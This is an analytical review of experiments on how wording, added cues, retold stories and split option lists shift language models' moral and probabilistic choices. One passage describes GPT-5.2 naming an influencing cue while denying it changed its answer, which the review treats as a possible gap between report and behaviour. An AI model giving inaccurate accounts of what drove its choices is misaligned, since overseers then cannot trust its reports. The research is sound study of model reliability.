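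Where the shift shrank, the model may have had a firmer preference for the safe option, but the information on the cards could also explain the change. The cards described both what each option would save and what it would lose, so a model that opened the cards on benefits and on the worst case had read a complete description. Complete descriptions also weaken framing effects in people. A better test would make the safe option more attractive with facts that do not restate the outcomes, such as a lower cost.

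The remaining effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came almost entirely from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, the models chose the safe option there 73% and 66% of the time, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. This is the loss version of the disease problem, so the models may have been following a familiar text. The wording is also incomplete in the way Mandel criticised, since it doesn't say that the other 200 will live.

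### Why reasoning models may be steadier

In *Mind the (DH) gap!*, Ge and colleagues compared 20 models on risky choices and found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording, while conversational models responded to it. The November study's results fit that division, since all six of its models answered without reasoning and all six were affected.

The October study fits it less well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before they answer, but the wording still changed their recommendations in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases. Those rates are about average for the seven models and worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 22.8%. The type of task may explain the difference. A model can calculate the expected values of a sure gain and a gamble, and it gets the same result whether the wording is "200 saved" or "400 lost". No such calculation settles whether someone should quit a part-time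 job to prepare for an exam. Reasoning models may be steady on gambles because they apply a rule, as the adults who shared tokens among zoo animals did, and not because they feel strongly about either option.

Saturation could also contribute to the result if these models always pick the option with the higher expected value. To rule this out, a tester would need gambles whose expected values are so close that the model picks each about half the time.

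### A vote between survival and cooperation

The largest effect in these experiments came from a task on which models had no obvious reason to hold a position. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. People who choose A always live, and people who choose B die if too few others choose it. One version began with the outcome for the individual: "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other described the outcomes for the group, and said that everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second.

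Individual model families changed even more. Mistral's three models chose A in 59 of 60 answers to the first version (the other was not a valid choice) and B in all 60 answers to the second. A tester who had seen only one version would have called their choice firm. But the low temperature of 0.1 exaggerates small preferences, so nearly unanimous answers are poor evidence of a strong one. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by ten, so a model that chooses A 60% of the time at temperature 1 chooses it 98% of the time at 0.1.

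The two versions are not strictly equivalent, although the study presents them as such:

- Only the first version says outright that people who choose A survive. In the second, a reader has to work out that A is always safe.
- Only the second says that everyone survives if most people choose B. The first leaves this to be inferred from the condition under which B-choosers die.
- If exactly half choose B, the first version does not condemn them to death, and the second gives no outcome.
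- The first says that "every living human" must choose, and the second does not say who is voting.

An exact tie is so unlikely that it hardly matters, but the other differences matter because each version leaves out a fact that favours the option it makes less attractive. A careful reader could work out most of the missing facts, but one version still draws attention to personal safety and the other to saving everyone. The experiment therefore lies somewhere between an incomplete rewording and a change of emphasis. Its 64.5-point gap is strong evidence that presentation matters on an unfamiliar problem, but weaker evidence that models contradict themselves. A fairer test would give both versions the same full list of outcomes and change only the order.

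Saturation cannot explain a gap this large, because it can hide a shift but not create one. It may explain why reasoning appeared to help. Without visible reasoning, the share of answers choosing B rose from 5.4% in the first version to 81.1% in the second, a gap of 76 points. With reasoning, it rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, a gap of 25 points. In log-odds, however, the shifts were about 4.3 without reasoning and 4.7 with it. Models that reasoned chose A more often under both wordings, but they may have been just as sensitive to the change. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of answers came from different mixes of models and the 0.3% represents a single answer out of 362.

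## Tests with retold stories, added cues and changed settings

Some tests also change more than the wording. Researchers have added sentences that take a side, retold stories from another point of view, and asked for an answer as part of a news article. These changes add content or emphasis, so a model that changes its answer isn't always making a mistake.

These experiments still help us judge whether a firm stance protects a model from framing effects, because several of them recorded how strongly the models favored one side before the change.

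### One cue for each side

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked each question with no cue, with a cue favouring one answer, and with the same cue flipped to favour the other. They tested five models (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B), with and without reasoning, on three sets of questions.

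The main set was a triage task, in which the model chooses which of two groups to save from death. Each group has one to ten people, and the groups differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. The second set came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. It describes two people and asks, for example, which of them was forgetful, without giving evidence either way. Blandfort and colleagues removed the answer "unknown", so the models had to pick someone. The third set came from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems, such as whether to play an important football match with an injury. The cues in this set named a value, such as courage, instead of a group of people.

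The table shows the seven cues as they would appear in the triage task when they favour poor people, with the average results for that task.

| Cue | What the prompt adds | Average shift in points | Significant shifts that went the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Three earlier answers that save the favoured group although it is smaller | 21 | 9% |
| Role-play | "You are a poor person" | 19 | 5% |
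| Appeal to virtue | "A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor poor people" | 16 | 31% |
| Emotional appeal | "It would make me really happy if you favoured poor people" | 16 | 8% |
| User preference | "I personally would prefer to save poor people" | 16 | 10% |
| Survey | "In a recent survey, people preferred saving poor people over rich people" | 11 | 31% |
| Weak evidence | "I think I heard somewhere that people tend to prefer saving poor people" | 7 | 38% |

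On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a given answer by 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Running the same questions again without a cue changed it by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. In one extreme case on BBQ, the appeal to virtue changed how often DeepSeek chose an answer from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which age group the appeal favoured.

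### Strong leans moved at least as far

If a strong lean protected the models, the cues should have had less effect on the comparisons where the models leaned. The next table shows the results for the five triage comparisons, averaged over models, reasoning settings and cues. The last column is calculated from the published average choice rates.

| Comparison | Chose the second group without a cue | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds | Shift in log-odds, from average rates |
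|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or rich | 25% | 15 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| Young or old | 33% | 20 | 1.36 | 0.81 |
| Left- or right-handed | 50% | 15 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Male or female | 53% | 11 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| American or Nigerian | 56% | 13 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The models clearly preferred to save poor people and had no overall preference about handedness, but the cues shifted both comparisons by 15 points. In log-odds, the wealth comparison shifted almost twice as much as the handedness comparison.

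This doesn't show that leaning made the models easier to move, because the published log-odds figures average the size of each shift regardless of its direction, so random error inflates them. Log-odds are also very noisy when a model nearly always gives the same answer. With 800 answers to each version, a model that chooses one group 1% of the time would show an average shift of about 0.4 by chance alone. The last column largely avoids this problem by averaging the choice rates first, though this also lets shifts in opposite directions cancel out. On that measure, the shifts for wealth and handedness were about equal. Neither measure suggests that the lean towards poor people protected the models.

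Blandfort and colleagues also plotted the strength of each lean in the triage task against the size of the shift that cues produced. Cues favouring the preferred group tended to have slightly more effect than cues against it, but the relationship was weak and the scatter was very large.

A 50% baseline in this comparison need not mean indifference. Each group is the larger one equally often, so a model that always saves more lives will choose left-handed people half the time. The models chose the larger group 97% of the time with reasoning and 82% without. A cue can change few answers from a model that follows this rule strictly, except when the groups are the same size or nearly so. Cues may therefore have shifted the handedness results less than they would have in undecided models.

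The same rule could explain an odd result about reasoning. The models chose their preferred group 67% of the time without reasoning and only 55% with it. In the four models with a reasoning setting, the average shift in log-odds also fell with reasoning, from 1.15 to 0.94, though it should have risen if weaker preferences made models easier to sway. On BBQ, where there are no lives to count, reasoning made three of four models easier to steer.

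### What the regression predicts

Blandfort and colleagues conclude that a model's baseline preference poorly predicts how it responds to influence. In their regression, the baseline explains only 7% to 12% of the variation within each set of questions (R² of 0.07 to 0.12). This does not prove that firm leans offer no protection.

But the regression predicts asymmetry, the difference between how far a cue moves the model one way and how far the same cue moves it the other way. A model that moves by 2 units of log-odds in both directions has an asymmetry of zero, and so does a model that moves by 0.1 in both. The regression therefore can't show whether firmly leaning models move less.

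In the triage tests, a model's baseline preference, measured without a cue, was a poor guide to which way it was easier to push. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had no detectable baseline preference between saving men and saving women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save women 99% of the time. Of the triage conditions with no significant baseline preference, 44% had a significant asymmetry in how easily the model was pushed each way.

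Where models did have a preference, whether they were easier to push towards it or away from it depended on the set of questions. On BBQ, models that leaned further were easier to push back towards the middle (a correlation of −0.37). For example, when asked which of two people fitted an unflattering description, they chose the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues pointing to the other person cut this to 49%, while cues pointing to the low-income person raised it only to 71%. On triage, models were somewhat easier to push further in the direction they already leaned (a correlation of 0.26). For DailyDilemmas, the paper gives a correlation of −0.36 in the main text and 0.07 in an appendix, so it is unclear which direction was easier.

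### When a cue backfires

Some cues moved a model away from the side they favoured, which Blandfort and colleagues call backfiring. For example, GPT-5.2 with no reasoning chose to save young people over old people 57% of the time. This rose to 90% when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but it also rose, to 70%, when the user preferred saving the old. The same thing happened with all ten rephrasings of the cue.

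In the triage task, 17.7% of the significant shifts were backfires, meaning the model moved in the opposite direction to the cue. The rate was 13% both when the model had no significant preference and when the cue favoured the group it already preferred. It was 26% (43 of 165) when the cue went against a significant preference. Such a cue can therefore strengthen the model's preference, which is a kind of resistance, but in the other 122 cases the model moved in the direction of the cue.

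These rates also depend a lot on GPT-5.2, which produced roughly 35 of the 84 backfires in the triage task (estimated from the published rates). Backfires made up 10.5% of significant shifts on BBQ and only 0.2% on DailyDilemmas, where the cues didn't name the people or actions involved.

The models' reasoning suggests that many backfires in the triage task were overcorrections, in which a model treated the prompt's preference for one nationality or gender as discriminatory and shifted its choices away from that group. A small pilot with GPT-5.2 produced a large shift of this kind. The model had to choose which of two groups of visa applicants an office should process first, one linked to a Christian parish and the other to an Islamic centre. Without a cue, it chose the parish group 89% of the time. When the prompt mentioned that the office had usually put the parish group first, this fell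 to 11%. The model's strong initial preference did not protect it from the cue here, although it may have had a decent reason to change its answer, since an office might want to correct past favouritism.

Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their choice, and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of the answers from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. The researchers present this as a gap between what models report and what they do. That may be too harsh, because a cue that lowers a choice rate from 60% to 50% needs to change only one answer in ten, and denials in the other nine would be true. The finding is also almost entirely about GPT-5.2, which gave 5,100 of the 5,200 answers.

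### Moral dilemmas with one detail changed

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked a similar question about changes to the story itself. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

Each dilemma has up to three variations. The consequentialist one states the benefits of breaking the rule, here that killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes. The emotional one adds the hostages' terrified screams. The relational one replaces the hostages with "your family". Each variation gives a model more reason to break the rule, or at least makes an existing reason more vivid. Most people would see the relational one as a real change in the situation.

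Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked for 60 answers to each version. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. To find out whether rule-abiding models shifted less, they fitted a line relating each model's average rate of rule-breaking in the altered stories to its rate in the original ones. A slope of 1 would mean every model shifts by the same amount, and the slope would be above 1 if rule-abiding models were more resistant.

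| Variation | Slope (95% interval) | Implied shift for a model that breaks the rule 20% of the time | Implied shift for a model that breaks it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 1.07 (0.86 to 1.28) | 8.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Emotional | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Relational | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.04) | 7.8 points | 4.5 points |

None of the slopes differs significantly from 1, and Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity to context is independent of the baseline preference. The intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. They are consistent with moderate protection from the consequentialist variation, and with the opposite effect in the other two, where the more rule-abiding models appear to have shifted further.

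A larger problem is that each point on these graphs is a model's average over all its dilemmas, so the regression can't show whether a given model moves less on the dilemmas where its stance is firm. Suppose two models are each undecided on a fifth of the dilemmas, and the emotional details move those by 40 points and the rest not at all. Both models shift by 8 points on average, even if one keeps the rule in nearly all the remaining dilemmas and the other breaks it in half of them. The slope would be 1, even though neither model moved on any dilemma where its stance was firm.

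The appendices give results closer to the level of individual dilemmas. Models that were split nearly 50/50 between the two actions on more of the original dilemmas also reversed their usual answer more often. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions, with few evenly split dilemmas but many reversals. On a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some models went from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it after the story mentioned the harm that the action would prevent. Their original answers were perfectly repeatable, but as with Huang's most decisive models, that can happen even when the underlying stance only slightly favors one side.

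In a few dilemmas, however, the models' answers were mostly stable. When the story contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations barely changed the models' answers, although they changed people's answers a good deal. Most models also kept their answer on assisted death when the story stressed the patient's agony. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this is because the models are trained to follow instructions and safety rules. The evidence is a qualitative comparison of 20 dilemmas, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the triage results, in which a rule about saving more lives seemed to give more protection against framing than a preference did.

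### Who is to blame on Reddit

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a much larger test using real stories, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged who was at fault (the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one) or declined to give a verdict. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts in 11 ways.

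Three of the rewrites changed trivial details, such as the weather. Two changed the point of view, either by telling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's jargon. The other six added a persuasive line, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The table shows how often each type of change altered the verdict. The second column is the share of posts on which the model gave different verdicts when it judged the unchanged post three times.

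| Model | Disagreed with itself | Trivial change | Point of view | Persuasive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |

The more repeatable models changed their verdicts less often when the point of view changed. But GPT-4.1, the most repeatable of the four, changed its verdicts slightly more often than the others when persuasive lines were added. For 37.9% of the posts, verdicts stayed the same through the trivial changes but not through a change in point of view.

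The point-of-view results probably overstate the effect of retelling the story, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a different evaluation prompt for each format. They also found that changing how the instructions were given could change many verdicts even when the story stayed the same. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt (where developers put standing instructions) changed 22.5%.

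Persuasive lines in which the narrator justified himself backfired, raising the share of verdicts against him by 1.9 points across all posts. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which made her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the line "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced that question, three of the four switched to blaming him. People often react to defensiveness the same way, and this reaction may sometimes be reasonable.

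### Do flips gather in ambiguous cases?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that the changes of verdict were concentrated in ambiguous posts. Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that blamed no one changed 54.0% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 30.2% for the latter, but it is the most fragile verdict on either figure.)

They also tested this with a direct measure of uncertainty. Each model judged 200 unaltered posts 15 times, and they calculated the entropy of its verdicts, scaled so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means all five verdicts were equally common. Verdicts changed more often on posts with higher entropy. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. This analysis makes the right comparison for the question, between different cases within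 the same model, unlike the regression in Contextual MoralChoice.

Much of the correlation comes from the way van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted flips. They compared one verdict on the original post with one verdict on each altered version, but an uncertain model often gives two different verdicts on the same post. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65% to 35% between two verdicts. Two answers drawn from that split will differ about 45% of the time, or somewhat less if the minority answers are spread over several verdicts. In their fitted curves, posts with this entropy flipped 35% to 55% of the time, so chance alone could account for most of those flips.

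At an entropy of 0.05, the split is about 98% to 2%, and two answers should differ only about 3% of the time. In the fitted curves, the flip rate at that entropy is 15% to 25%, so the rewriting changed some verdicts that were almost perfectly repeatable.

The data don't establish that the rewrites moved the repeatable verdicts more, because counting flips detects movement near a tie poorly. If a rewrite turned a 65–35 split into a 35–65 split, the flip rate would rise only from about 45% to 55%. Uncertain cases would also flip most if the researchers changed nothing, so the fact that they flip most is weak evidence that certainty protects a model.

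### Frames that always push against the first choice

*Framing Matters* presents FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. The researchers first recorded which option a model chose, then retold the case in a way meant to favour the other option, to test whether the model would keep its original choice. They compared each of these frames with a plain paraphrase.

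They report detailed results for three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Retelling the story in terms of values that favoured the option the model had not chosen reversed 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 22% for a paraphrase. Describing the other option's consequences as immediate and the chosen option's as distant reversed 23% to 38%, compared with 16% to 23% for a paraphrase. Making the other option more vivid reversed no more decisions than a paraphrase did.

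In at least three quarters of the reversals caused by value-laden retelling, the probability of choosing the original option moved by 15 percentage points or more. Most reversals were therefore larger than a small shift from, say, 51% to 49%, although many of the models may still have started fairly close to 50%.

The same researchers found that supplying a model with a fixed set of values reduced its sensitivity to framing, whether they put the values in the prompt or adjusted the model's activations. Of the experiments, this comes closest to making a stance firmer and checking whether it moves less. But a statement of values in the prompt is also a directed cue, so it may have offset the frame without making the stance firmer.

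### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the choice the same and changed the setting. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared two options either as a standalone task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A change of answer is harder to interpret here than in the other tests, because a model that writes a script for someone else may be predicting what that person would say.

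In the first experiment, the models ranked 15 countries on six traits. For subjective traits, such as having "better vibes", a country's rank differed significantly between at least two settings in 89.3% of cases. For the two objective traits, democracy and life expectancy, the figure was 51.3%. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the setting matters most where a decision has the least objective grounding. They may well be right. The result shows that knowledge helps, but it doesn't show that conviction does, because knowing which of two countries has the higher life expectancy is different from holding a firm stance.

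The second experiment is more relevant because it concerned what the models valued. The models compared 50 outcomes, such as an averted death in a certain region, a gift of money, the rescue of 100 elephants or a nuclear war. The overall ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. An outcome's rank changed significantly in 7% of comparisons between settings for world events, 24% for human lives and 34% for animals.

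Trhlik and colleagues again attribute the difference to objective grounding, but the spacing between the values would produce the same pattern. Nuclear war is so much worse than almost anything else on the list that its value could change a lot without affecting its rank. The lives of people in different regions have similar values, so a small change is enough to reorder them.

The values themselves seemed to change even though the overall ranking was stable, so a tester who looked only at the ranking would have missed the change. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the change because it compares the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates.

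### Why firm leans can move without flipping

Answers near a tie flip most often, but strong leans are not clearly harder to move. Both can be true because a push of the same strength reverses only the answers that start close to the tie. Saturation alone would therefore produce the pattern that van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe, even without the chance disagreements.

The audit by Blandfort and colleagues deserves the most weight because it reports shifts in log-odds for both strong and weak leans. Its triage results show no protection, but they cover only five comparisons, and a rule about saving more lives complicates the neutral ones, so a modest protective effect could easily have gone undetected. The studies of argument suggest something similar. In PReSS, the repeatability of an answer only weakly predicted whether the model would keep it after a counterargument.

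Rules and explicit orders have held up somewhat better than leans, but they can fail too. Models that reasoned about the triage task nearly always saved the larger group, but they did so far less often when the prompt included three examples of saving the smaller one. On both triage and BBQ, reasoning more than tripled the effect of such examples. In their reasoning, the models often took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule and followed that rule instead, which may explain the larger effect.

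## Tests that split one alternative into several

Splitting an alternative changes a question less than adding a cue or retelling the story does, because it only lengthens the list of options. Most experiments that test splitting on AI systems use questions with a right answer, such as what a bank's customer is asking for, so they are better evidence about how splitting works than about values.

### How naming the parts adds weight

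The best-known psychological account of unpacking is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler presented in *Support Theory*. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

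P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions.

Suppose a neighbour is guessing whether the family from the earlier example spent Saturday at the beach or somewhere in town. If both descriptions have a support of 3, the neighbour puts the chance of each at 50%. Replacing "somewhere in town" with "the museum, the cinema or the market" may bring to mind reasons for going to each, and raise the support for a day in town to 5. The neighbour then puts the chance of a day in town at 5/8, or about 63%, and the chance of the beach at about 38%, despite having learned nothing new.

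Brenner and Koehler explain that "somewhere in town" is an implicit disjunction, which covers several possibilities without listing them, while "the museum, the cinema or the market" is an explicit one. Unpacking the first into the second increases its support. A tester can also ask about each place separately, and later versions of the theory allow the total to rise again at this step. Separating the two steps is useful because naming the parts inside one option can have a different effect from giving each part its own line.

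The theory also predicts that when people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, the probabilities will tend to add up to more than 100%. Each judgement compares one named possibility with the unnamed others as a group, and that group gets too little support.

### What people pick from a divided list

Support theory describes judgments of likelihood, not preferences. The closest evidence on choices comes from *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, by Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein. In one study, people chose a charity to receive $10. Half of them saw three animal charities on separate lines and three environmental charities together on one line, and the other half saw the reverse. In the first group, 85% chose an animal charity, compared with 53% in the second. Both lists named all six charities, so the difference came from which ones had their own lines.

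The effect averaged 28 percentage points across seven studies. A wish for variety cannot explain it, because each person picked only one item. Extra attention to the separate lines isn't a good explanation either, because it should make unpleasant options less popular. Yet 82% of people chose an indoor chore when the indoor chores had separate lines, compared with 44% when they shared one line.

Tannenbaum and colleagues think that people take a separate line on a menu as a sign that an item is popular. In one study, people guessed that items with their own lines were 23 points more popular. When people estimated the popularity of each category before they saw the menu, the effect on their choices fell from 41 points to 29, so the inference seems to explain part of the effect. If language models make the same inference, they respond to a split partly because of what it implies about the items'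 popularity.

Another of the seven studies is relevant to firm positions. In it, 801 people said how much of $10 they would give to a stranger, first picking a range and then an exact amount. When the menu had four ranges above $2 and one below, 73% gave at least $2, compared with 54% when it had four ranges below $2 and one above. About half gave exactly nothing or exactly $5, which suggests they were following a simple rule. Among the others, the figures were 76% and 32%, a gap more than twice as large.

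The published figures imply that the menu did not push the people who gave $0 or $5 towards larger gifts. This fits the earlier evidence that a rule can protect people better than a strong feeling does. But the researchers identified these people by what they gave after seeing the menu, so they had no independent measure of how firm each person's stance was. Experience offers only limited protection, since in related research on hypothetical medical cases, splitting the list of treatments still shifted practising physicians' prescriptions by 11 points.

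Splitting outcomes rather than options can also affect choices. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, asked 400 people to choose between pairs of gambles. Each gamble was a row in a table, and each column was a possible event, with a width that matched its probability. They then took the column in which the safer gamble paid more and split it into two or more columns with the same payoffs.

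The first split increased the choice of the safer gamble by about 19.5 points. A second split added another 6 or 7 points, and a third added little. In one set of choices, the share choosing the safer gamble rose from 57% to 73%, 78% and 80% after one, two and three splits. The gains also shrank in log-odds (0.68, 0.31 and 0.09), so saturation cannot explain the decline. According to the researchers' regression, moving the split columns to the far right of the table would reduce the effect by roughly 9 points.

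People still chose between two gambles, so this is not quite unpacking. It is more like describing a flood wall as protecting "the school, the clinic and the mill" instead of "three buildings". Language models can also be sensitive to how finely a tester divides the evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports shifts of 10 to 33 points from splitting the same evidence into more records.

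### What one duplicate costs

Some AI systems score each option without looking at the others, and then convert the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

where z is an option's score. The difference between two options' scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other when they are the only two on the list. Suppose the town can build the flood wall or renovate the library, and the tester lists the library twice under slightly different names. If both entries get the same score, the library has two terms in the sum and the wall has one.

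| Wall's lead over the library, in log-odds | Wall's share, library listed once | Wall's share, library listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 73% | 58% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

In every row, the duplicate lowers the wall's log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69. The drop in percentage points is smaller at a lead of 3 only because probabilities saturate near 100%.

Listing the library k times reduces the wall's lead by ln k. Listing it twice can remove the wall's majority only if the wall's share started below two thirds. With a lead of 3, the wall would keep its majority until the library was listed 21 times.

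The effect of real unpacking is less predictable. If the tester replaces "renovate a public building" with "renovate the library" and "renovate the pool", the wall loses the full 0.69 only if each building scores as high as the general description did, and it loses nothing if each scores 0.69 lower. The softmax does not ensure that the parts together get the same weight as the general description.

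A system that reads the whole list can do better because it can notice that two entries are nearly the same. In a standard example from choice theory, a commuter is equally happy to travel by car or by red bus. If the bus company paints half of its buses blue, a softmax with equal scores gives the car a third of the trips. A sensible commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between red and blue buses.

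### A duplicate option in Jev

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested which of these patterns Jev follows. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a decision model, meaning it returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. Rajput and colleagues asked it to sort customer requests and news stories by subject. For each text, they offered the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option.

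Every kind of third option moved the log-odds between the original two options. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically moved them by 0.20 to 0.23 on the two main datasets, while repeating an identical comparison moved them by 0.15 to 0.17. A paraphrase of the wrong answer moved them most, by 0.43 to 0.52.

On the bank messages, adding the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 15% of all items. The rate was 31% in contested items, where both original labels had received at least 5% of the probability. These two figures imply a rate of about 7% in the other items. Adding an option that was not a paraphrase changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of all items, and asking again changed it in about 1%.

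Adding the paraphrase lowered the right label's average probability on contested items only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas a pure softmax would have cut it to about 49% if the paraphrase and the original wrong answer had scored equally. The paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong answer it resembled. Some of the changed choices may have been from that wrong answer to its paraphrase, which scored higher than the original in a quarter of the items. Others may have gone to the right answer because the wrong answer's probability was now split. A tester who looks only at the top choice can therefore find a large effect even when the combined probability of equivalent answers has barely changed.

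Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two small local models. The table shows how much adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer shifted the log-odds of the right label against the two wrong options combined. The last column applies that shift to a model that chooses the flood wall 60% of the time.

| System | Shift in log-odds | A 60% share would become |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal softmax with equal scores | −0.69 | 43% |
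| Kev-4B, which scores options separately | −0.56 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which reads the whole list | −0.43 | 49% |
| Jev | −0.11 | 57% |
| Perfectly consistent model | 0 | 60% |

Qwen3.5-4B-Base is the only ordinary language model in the table, and most of the dilution remained even though it read the whole list. Its odds were much less stable than Jev's, typically moving by 0.7 to 1.1 when an option was added. But it is small and has no training as an assistant, so a large chatbot could behave differently.

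Longer lists caused larger shifts in Jev. With 255 options, most of them from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was about 1 in log-odds, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the dependence on the list, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

Choices changed more often on contested items, as expected from saturation. But Rajput and colleagues measured shifts in log-odds only on those items, so the study doesn't show whether a strong lead for one option protects a decision from the effect of splitting an alternative.

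### Probabilities that do not add up

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) checked the predictions of support theory more directly. They tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 questions with exactly three possible labels, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

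Jev showed one of the two human patterns that Li and colleagues looked for. When it rated the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen's added up to 0.71, based on the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

Neither system showed the other pattern, the unpacking effect. People tend to give "X or Y" a higher probability than "not Z", although the two are equivalent when X, Y and Z are the only labels. Jev gave "X or Y" a probability 5 points lower than "not Z", and Qwen gave it one 6 points lower, so naming the parts of an option seems to have the opposite effect in these two systems. Each question was tested with only one wording, so another wording might change the result.

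Li and colleagues also compared confident answers with uncertain ones. The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.142 on average when its first answer was between 30% and 70%, but by only 0.018 when that answer was at most 10% or at least 90%. The mismatch also shrank in log-odds, from 0.64 to 0.24, so the difference is probably not explained solely by probabilities having little room to move near 0% and 100%. This is one of the few signs that a confident answer can be steadier under rewording.

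Qwen showed nothing similar. Its mismatch in log-odds was 2.64 where it was most confident, compared with 2.15 overall. In 196 of 480 cases, it rejected both a statement and its negation. Part of the problem was how the researchers read out the probabilities, because the average mismatch fell from 0.293 to 0.122 when Qwen wrote them down. The test of confidence is also limited because it changed the wording without splitting any option, concerned facts, and measured confidence from one of the two answers being compared.

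### When "A or B" scores below A

Merging two options into one is the reverse of unpacking. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tried this on d3, a family of decision models that answer questions about images. In one example, the smallest model had to say where a guitar was in relation to a dog. It gave 98% to the correct answer, "upper left". When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into a single option, the model gave that option 31% and chose "center".

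A merged option can never be less likely than one of its members, but the smallest model often treated it that way. Across 3,427 merged options, it gave an average of 11.5 points less than the members had received separately. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most likely member. The largest model's average shortfall was smaller, at 5.4 points. The direction matches Tannenbaum and colleagues' result in people, since options received more points on separate lines than when they shared one.

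The smallest model's average shortfall was almost as large on questions it had originally answered correctly (11.0 points) as on the others (12.2 points). Training it further on correct answers made it more confident and more accurate, but the shortfall grew slightly, to 12.3 points. These shortfalls are measured in probability, so we can't tell from them whether confident answers shifted less in log-odds. But as the guitar example shows, even an answer with a probability of 98% can fall sharply when the list changes.

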